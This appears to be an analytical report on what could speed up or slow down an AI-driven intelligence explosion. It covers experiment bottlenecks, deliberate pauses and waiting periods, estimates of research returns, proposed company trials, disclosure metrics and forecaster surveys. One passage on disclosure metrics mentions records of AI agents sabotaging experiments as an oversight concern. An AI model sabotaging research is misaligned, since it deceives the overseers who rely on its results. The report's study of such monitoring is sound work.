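Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, when determining it in a laboratory might once have taken months or years. It can do this because it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over about half a century. No comparable collection exists for many other questions, such as whether a new drug damages the liver after a year of use. Simulating every molecule from the laws of physics isn't a practical alternative, because the computation needed for an exact answer generally rises exponentially with the number of electrons. Researchers use approximations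 instead, and need experiments to find out where these are wrong.

How much physical experiments slow AI progress depends on which feedback loop is driving it. Software research needs almost none. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that even in chip technology, the slowest work, such as basic materials science, drives only a small part of progress. They expect faster kinds of research to come first and help speed up the slower work. This is plausible for chip design, but less so for new materials or manufacturing processes, where research is largely physical trial and error.

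The time that physical experiments take also complicates DeepMind's definition of ASI, which requires a system to do ten years of expert work in a year or less. No system, however intelligent, can do that if the work requires a five-year trial. An AI might therefore think far better than any human organisation and still not meet the definition in much of medicine.

### Slowing down on purpose

People can also decide to slow AI down. This bottleneck can appear or disappear suddenly, so researchers can't predict it from data on chips or algorithms. It depends on who can stop the work, what they would lose by stopping and whether others would stop too.

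A test case came in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

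Anthropic's six-week delay probably has a tiny effect on the whole field. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. A small effect makes sense because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and can start the delayed run with better methods, while its competitors keep training. If two companies are level and only one pauses, the pause may not change when a given ability is first reached.

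A rule that applied to every generation of AI would slow progress much more. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

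Forethought's toy model shows how much such a wait could slow an explosion that would otherwise take 8 months. The figures below assume that every doubling of software efficiency requires a new model and that research stops during the wait.

| Waiting period | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8 |
| 14 days | 12 | 17 |
| 60 days | 27 | 47 |
| 90 days | 37 | 67 |

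Even a two-week wait at each step prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, because no step can take less than two weeks. Real waiting periods would have less effect, since research with older models would continue and a new model might bring several doublings at once. But a short wait at every step can slow progress far more than a single long pause, especially late in an intelligence explosion, when each step would otherwise take days.

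A July proposal by the AI Futures Project, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), goes much further. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power over more companies and countries. The group thinks people can gain time to prepare for superintelligence but can't prevent it.

Local voters are already slowing the growth in hardware, though mostly for reasons other than slowing AI. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited electricity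 bills, water use and air pollution. A company that loses one town can often build in another, so these votes probably delayed the industry by months without reducing the computing power it can eventually get. They could reduce it if whole states restricted data centres, because sites with a large power connection are scarce.

Competition discourages restraint by both companies and countries. A company that waits risks losing customers and staff to those that don't, so companies are more willing to accept a rule that also binds their rivals than to stop alone. A country that restricts data centres may see them built elsewhere. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think China and the Gulf states could be important in an explosion that relies on new factories, because they can expand industry quickly and regulate it less.

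The kind of explosion also determines who could stop it. Advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, so any of several governments could hold up an explosion that needed new hardware. A software explosion could happen inside one company, on chips it already has. Restrictions on new chips or data centres would come too late to prevent it, and outsiders might not know it had begun.

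## Experiments, company data and forecasts that could settle the disputes

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI make the best case that nobody can know yet. They estimated the returns to research, r, for language models in two ways and got results on opposite sides of the threshold. Measuring research effort by published papers gives an r of 1.89. The other estimate uses OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, and its computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, while training efficiency improved about threefold a year. Computing power made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so Ho and Whitfill gave it two-thirds of the weight, which puts r at about 0.96.

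If the stock of chips were fixed and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and experiments were 1, only thinking, which makes up a third of research effort, would keep growing, and both estimates would fall by two-thirds.

| Measure of research effort | r while chips keep growing | r with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.32 |

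If σ were above 1, the discount for fixed chips would disappear, and whether an explosion is possible would depend on the choice between papers and company resources. The public evidence doesn't rule out any of this.

Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software has improved at a steady rate, because they had only average growth rates. That may be wrong, since Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. It is also unclear how to count smarter AI, since most models of an explosion represent progress only as more copies. These estimates of r could be too low if smarter researchers are worth far more than extra ones, or too high if progress means gains in intelligence and not in efficiency.

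Some outcomes may be more likely than others. But further analysis of the same public figures would probably just add more values to the table, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments.

### Testing data and scale

One of their proposals is to measure how much software progress came from better data. Patel and Han did this on a small scale by training old and new model designs on old and new text. Repeating their tests with models ten times larger and ten times as much text would cost about 100 times as much per run. Testing seven designs on each of seven text collections takes 49 runs at each size.

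Even a very good version would show only where past gains came from. Ho and Whitfill point out that AI might get better at checking and filtering data and at building training environments. So finding that data played a large role would make an intelligence explosion less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

Another open question is whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for a few components, but only at small sizes. If each run costs ten times as much as the last, the largest accounts for about 90% of the total cost. Skipping it saves most of the money but leaves out the size that matters most. Only a few companies can afford tests at the scale of the best models. Those companies could limit the cost by retesting a random sample of ideas. The sample would have to include ideas that failed in small runs, because some of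 them may work in larger ones.

### Taking away the chips

Ho and Whitfill's most direct test of whether a shortage of computing power slows research would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much they improve algorithms. Comparing existing teams is a poor substitute because managers tend to give more chips to the teams they expect to do well.

A timid version of this trial would fail. Suppose thinking and computing power have equal weights in Davidson's formula, and a company gives some teams more thinking but no more chips. Their output would rise by these factors:

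| σ | Four times the thinking | A hundred times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 |

People who disagree completely about an explosion expect almost the same result from a fourfold increase in thinking. Research output also varies a lot between equally good teams. If it typically varies by a factor of two, the company would need about 340 teams in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of telling a σ of 0.61 from a σ of 1, and about 3,100 per group to tell 0.83 from 1. With a hundredfold increase, about six teams per group would be enough for the first comparison and about 30 for the second.

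A company could raise a team's ratio of thinking to computing power a hundredfold by taking away 99% of its chips, since nobody can give the team a hundred times as much good thinking today. Under the formula, the team would keep 2.7% of its output if σ is 0.61, 6% if it is 0.83 and 10% if it is 1.

The result is harder to interpret because the weights are unknown. If computing power had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the team would keep 7% of its output even at a σ of 0.61. Adding a group that keeps a quarter of its chips would help tell the two cases apart, since it would keep 62% of its output with the lower weight and only 43–50% with equal weights. But detecting that difference would again take more than a hundred teams per group.

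AI agents could make such numbers feasible, because a company can start hundreds of identical teams at once. But the results would describe only one generation of agents. Identical agents also tend to have the same ideas, so 300 identical teams would provide less information than 300 different ones.

The trial should also vary the size of the model that teams try to improve. If teams with few chips did well on a small model but badly on a large one, that would support Whitfill and Wu's version in which experiments have to grow with the models. The trial should last long enough for people to change how they work, perhaps a year, since a team that has just lost its chips will still plan as if it had them.

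The output is easier to measure if the task is narrow. One possible measure is the computation needed to match the error of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues say better algorithms have cut this 700-fold since then, or about 2.5-fold a year. There is already a public contest on a similar task, and METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) classifies the contributions by whether they came from people or agents. Such a contest provides little evidence about large models or about skills other than predicting text.

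Studying the obstacles to automation directly, for example whether AI can learn a job from a few examples, would help predict when AI can take over research, but not how much a hundred times more research can achieve on the same chips.

### Records that only the companies have

Experiments take time, and company files may already contain some of the answers. METR researchers (2026) say in a note about their work with Cunningham's other co-authors that they are least certain about how much a better model speeds up algorithmic improvement. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

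Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a wish list for companies:

- the computing power used to train each model since 2024, which outsiders now have to guess
- the number of researchers and engineers, by seniority and without other staff
- computing power for experiments, by research area and over time
- computing power for AI agents that do research, for which they found no public data at all
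- total research spending, with a price index to correct for cheaper chips and higher wages
- the share of technical advances that AI produced

Current estimates of the quantities used to calculate r differ widely. Two published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole process of developing a model are 3.5-fold and tenfold, or 1.8 and 3.3 doublings. The higher estimate would make r nearly twice as large.

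The missing figure for AI agents could matter as much, because it can change which side of the threshold r falls on even if agents take only a tenth of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose staff take 25% of the budget and double once a year, experiments take 65% and grow by 1.7 doublings a year, and agents take 10%. If efficiency and computing power for agents both grow by two doublings a year, r is about 1.3. If efficiency grows at the same rate but computing power for agents grows by 13 doublings a year, roughly the pace that OpenAI reported for internal coding in early 2026, r is about 0.75.

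Companies should also record which parts of their software AI improves. If a program uses half its computing power on a step that AI can improve and half on one it can't, reducing the first step's computing use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" like this, in which progress speeds up and then stalls. An outsider who saw only total efficiency might mistake the start of a growth spurt for an explosion.

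### What companies could publish

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and judge how hard each would be to collect and how much it would reveal to competitors. Several deal mainly with human oversight of AI, such as records of AI agents sabotaging experiments. These seven bear most directly on the bottlenecks:

| Metric | Ease of collection | Commercial sensitivity | Main weakness |
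|---|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the tasks and the people chosen |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of ability | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Doesn't separate algorithms, data and scale |
| Staff surveys | High | Low | People misjudge their own productivity |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time spent isn't output, and tracking raises privacy concerns |
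| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | High | Companies may define the categories differently |
| Computing power's share of research spending | High | Moderate | It also changes with chip prices and large training runs |

The budget and the division of computing power are the two most useful figures for estimating σ, but they are also among the more sensitive. Estimating r requires growth rates rather than absolute amounts. A company could set its research effort and its efficiency to 100 in January and publish only the changes, without revealing how many chips or researchers it has. It could also publish the changes a year late, when competitors would gain less from them.

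Industry totals would reveal less about each company, but if only three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum for the other two. For the most sensitive data, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments. Auditors could also check the underlying records and publish a single result, such as r with its margin of error. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to this approach, but its redactions limited what outsiders could learn.

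Data that companies collect in a hurry may be of little use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 judgement that its model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. The judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model already had top scores on most relevant tests. METR's own survey of technical workers is a better template, since it also asked how people divide their time, how much they use AI for each activity and how much they would have to be paid to stop using it.

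Anthropic and OpenAI accept part of the case for disclosure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up the company's own AI development, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the public needs to understand how AI drives research inside the laboratories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of both companies, says governments should consider making such disclosure compulsory. It says existing rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure.

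Companies may understate automation in both compulsory and voluntary reports if they fear government intervention. The metrics could also give little warning, because automating the last human task would barely change the measured share of work done by AI.

### A pilot study of forecasts

Until better data exists, forecasts can at least show which evidence people would find convincing. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed.

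The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. It is still open because the last eligible period covers 2027 and 2028. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled doesn't answer it, because that figure covers one company and uses a different measure.

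| Chance of a threefold acceleration (median) | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought refinements after a model's first training were the part of progress most likely to speed up, and that the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They also agreed that they would learn little from seeing AI beat people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected this by 2027.

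If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The two groups disagreed even more about the consequences for society. For four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, the experts' median estimates were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most of the experts thought such an acceleration would imply AGI, but the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

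These numbers are suggestive at best, because there were only 18 participants and a median can shift a lot when individual answers differ by orders of magnitude. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently.

Experts' record of forecasting AI is another reason for caution. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, however, and a reader noted that earlier models had already solved three of them collectively, though no single model had solved more than one. The result is good evidence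 that experts underestimate test scores, but weaker evidence about whether they also underestimate acceleration.

### Conditional forecasts and agreed tests

Superforecasters and experts were 12 percentage points apart in their forecasts of acceleration, but only 2.5 points apart when they assumed that AI could complete month-long research projects. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI will be able to do this, which people can observe. If it could, the superforecasters would move most of the way towards the experts.

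A complete conditional forecast also has to cover the case where AI fails. Suppose a superforecaster gives AI a 30% chance of passing and otherwise holds the median views. To be consistent, that person must give a threefold acceleration about a 4% chance if AI fails. The experts' median hardly moved when they assumed AI would pass, so either they already expected it to pass or they thought the result had little bearing on acceleration. Asking them for the chance of passing, and for the chance of acceleration in each case, would show which.

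Opponents can design a test together, which is called adversarial collaboration. Before running the test, they agree on the method, write down what each expects and say which results would change their minds. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists indicators that could be a starting point for such a test.

A company could run a joint test of whether progress can accelerate without more hardware by setting aside 10,000 chips, barring the team using them from drawing on results obtained on other chips, and measuring how long each doubling of efficiency takes. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost $175 million a year, which is small compared with the largest companies' budgets. The test wouldn't force the company to fall behind, as freezing its entire stock of chips would.

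Once AI does all the research, if λ is 0.6, the fourth doubling should take about 0.75 times as long as the first if r is 1.3, and 1.7 times as long if r is 0.7. Observers who can time each doubling to within about 15% could distinguish these cases fairly well after four doublings. They couldn't distinguish an r of 1.1 from an r of 0.9, because the fourth doubling would take 0.89 or 1.15 times as long as the first. The company could begin with today's agents and a constant human staff, but slow progress would then be weak evidence about full automation. It would also be difficult to keep outside ideas away from the team, and any that leaked in would make fixed hardware seem less limiting than it is.

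### Combining models

Even people who agree on the data can disagree about what it implies. Redwood Research compares how much faster staff would have to work for overall AI progress to double. Anthropic's estimate implies about 40 times, the AI Futures Project's model about 8 times and the Redwood author's own guess is about 5 times. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, the three predict:

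| Conversion | Progress if staff work 10 times as fast | Progress if staff work 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| AI Futures Project | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| Redwood Research | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |

A forecaster can give each of the three a weight and adjust the weights by how well each predicts new data. Suppose the weights start equal. A careful study then finds that staff work 10 times as fast and that progress is 2.2 times as fast as a result, with an error of about 20%. By Bayes' rule, the weights become 11%, 55% and 33%. The average forecast for a hundredfold staff speed-up rises only from 4.8 to 5.3, but the forecaster now has good reason to doubt the lowest figure.

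Forecasters should set each model's starting weight and the rule for updating the weights before they see the data, or they will be tempted to explain away bad predictions. They should also reserve some weight for the possibility that every model is wrong. Otherwise, the rule can only shift weight toward the best of the models they have, even if all of them are bad.

Forecasts from models that share assumptions shouldn't count as independent evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Epoch AI's GATE and an earlier model by Davidson both took their method for estimating the computing power needed to train AGI from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI training with the human brain. If that comparison is misleading, all three are wrong in the same direction.

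### A test for each dispute

No single experiment covers all the bottlenecks. Tadepalli's ranking of uncertainties suggests measuring efficiency first. But his model leaves out experiments, so a trial of computing budgets should get about the same priority. The table pairs each dispute with the test that seems most likely to change minds. The percentages for computing budgets assume equal weights.

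| Dispute | Best test | Result that should move sceptics | Result that should move people who expect an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does research get harder faster than AI speeds it up? | Efficiency and total research effort at one company, every few months | r stays clearly above 1 | r stays clearly below 1 |
| Can thinking replace experiments? | Random computing budgets that differ a hundredfold | Teams with 1% of the chips keep 10% of their output or more | They keep less than 3% |
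| Do small experiments find the best algorithms? | A random sample of ideas, retested in large training runs | Small and large runs rank the ideas alike | Many of the best ideas looked useless in small runs |
| Do human tasks hold research back? | Logs of what each project is waiting for | Waits for people shrink as AI improves | Waits for the same few human decisions keep growing |
| Can AI replace data from experts? | Effective compute needed for equal gains before and after AI passes the experts | The cost rises once | The cost keeps rising |
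| Does skill at AI research carry over to other work? | Effects of new training environments on unrelated skills | Gains spread further with each generation | Gains stay close to what AI practised |
| Can many copies pass a limit on one? | One agent against thousands, with equal total computing power | Groups solve problems that no single agent can | Groups are only faster |
| Can AI form new concepts? | Training on measurements from before a discovery | AI defines a new quantity that predicts new cases | AI fails, although a similar model can use the discovery after reading about it |
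| Can progress accelerate without more hardware? | A year or more of AI research on a fixed set of chips | Each doubling is shorter than the last | Each doubling is longer, even after AI does all the research |
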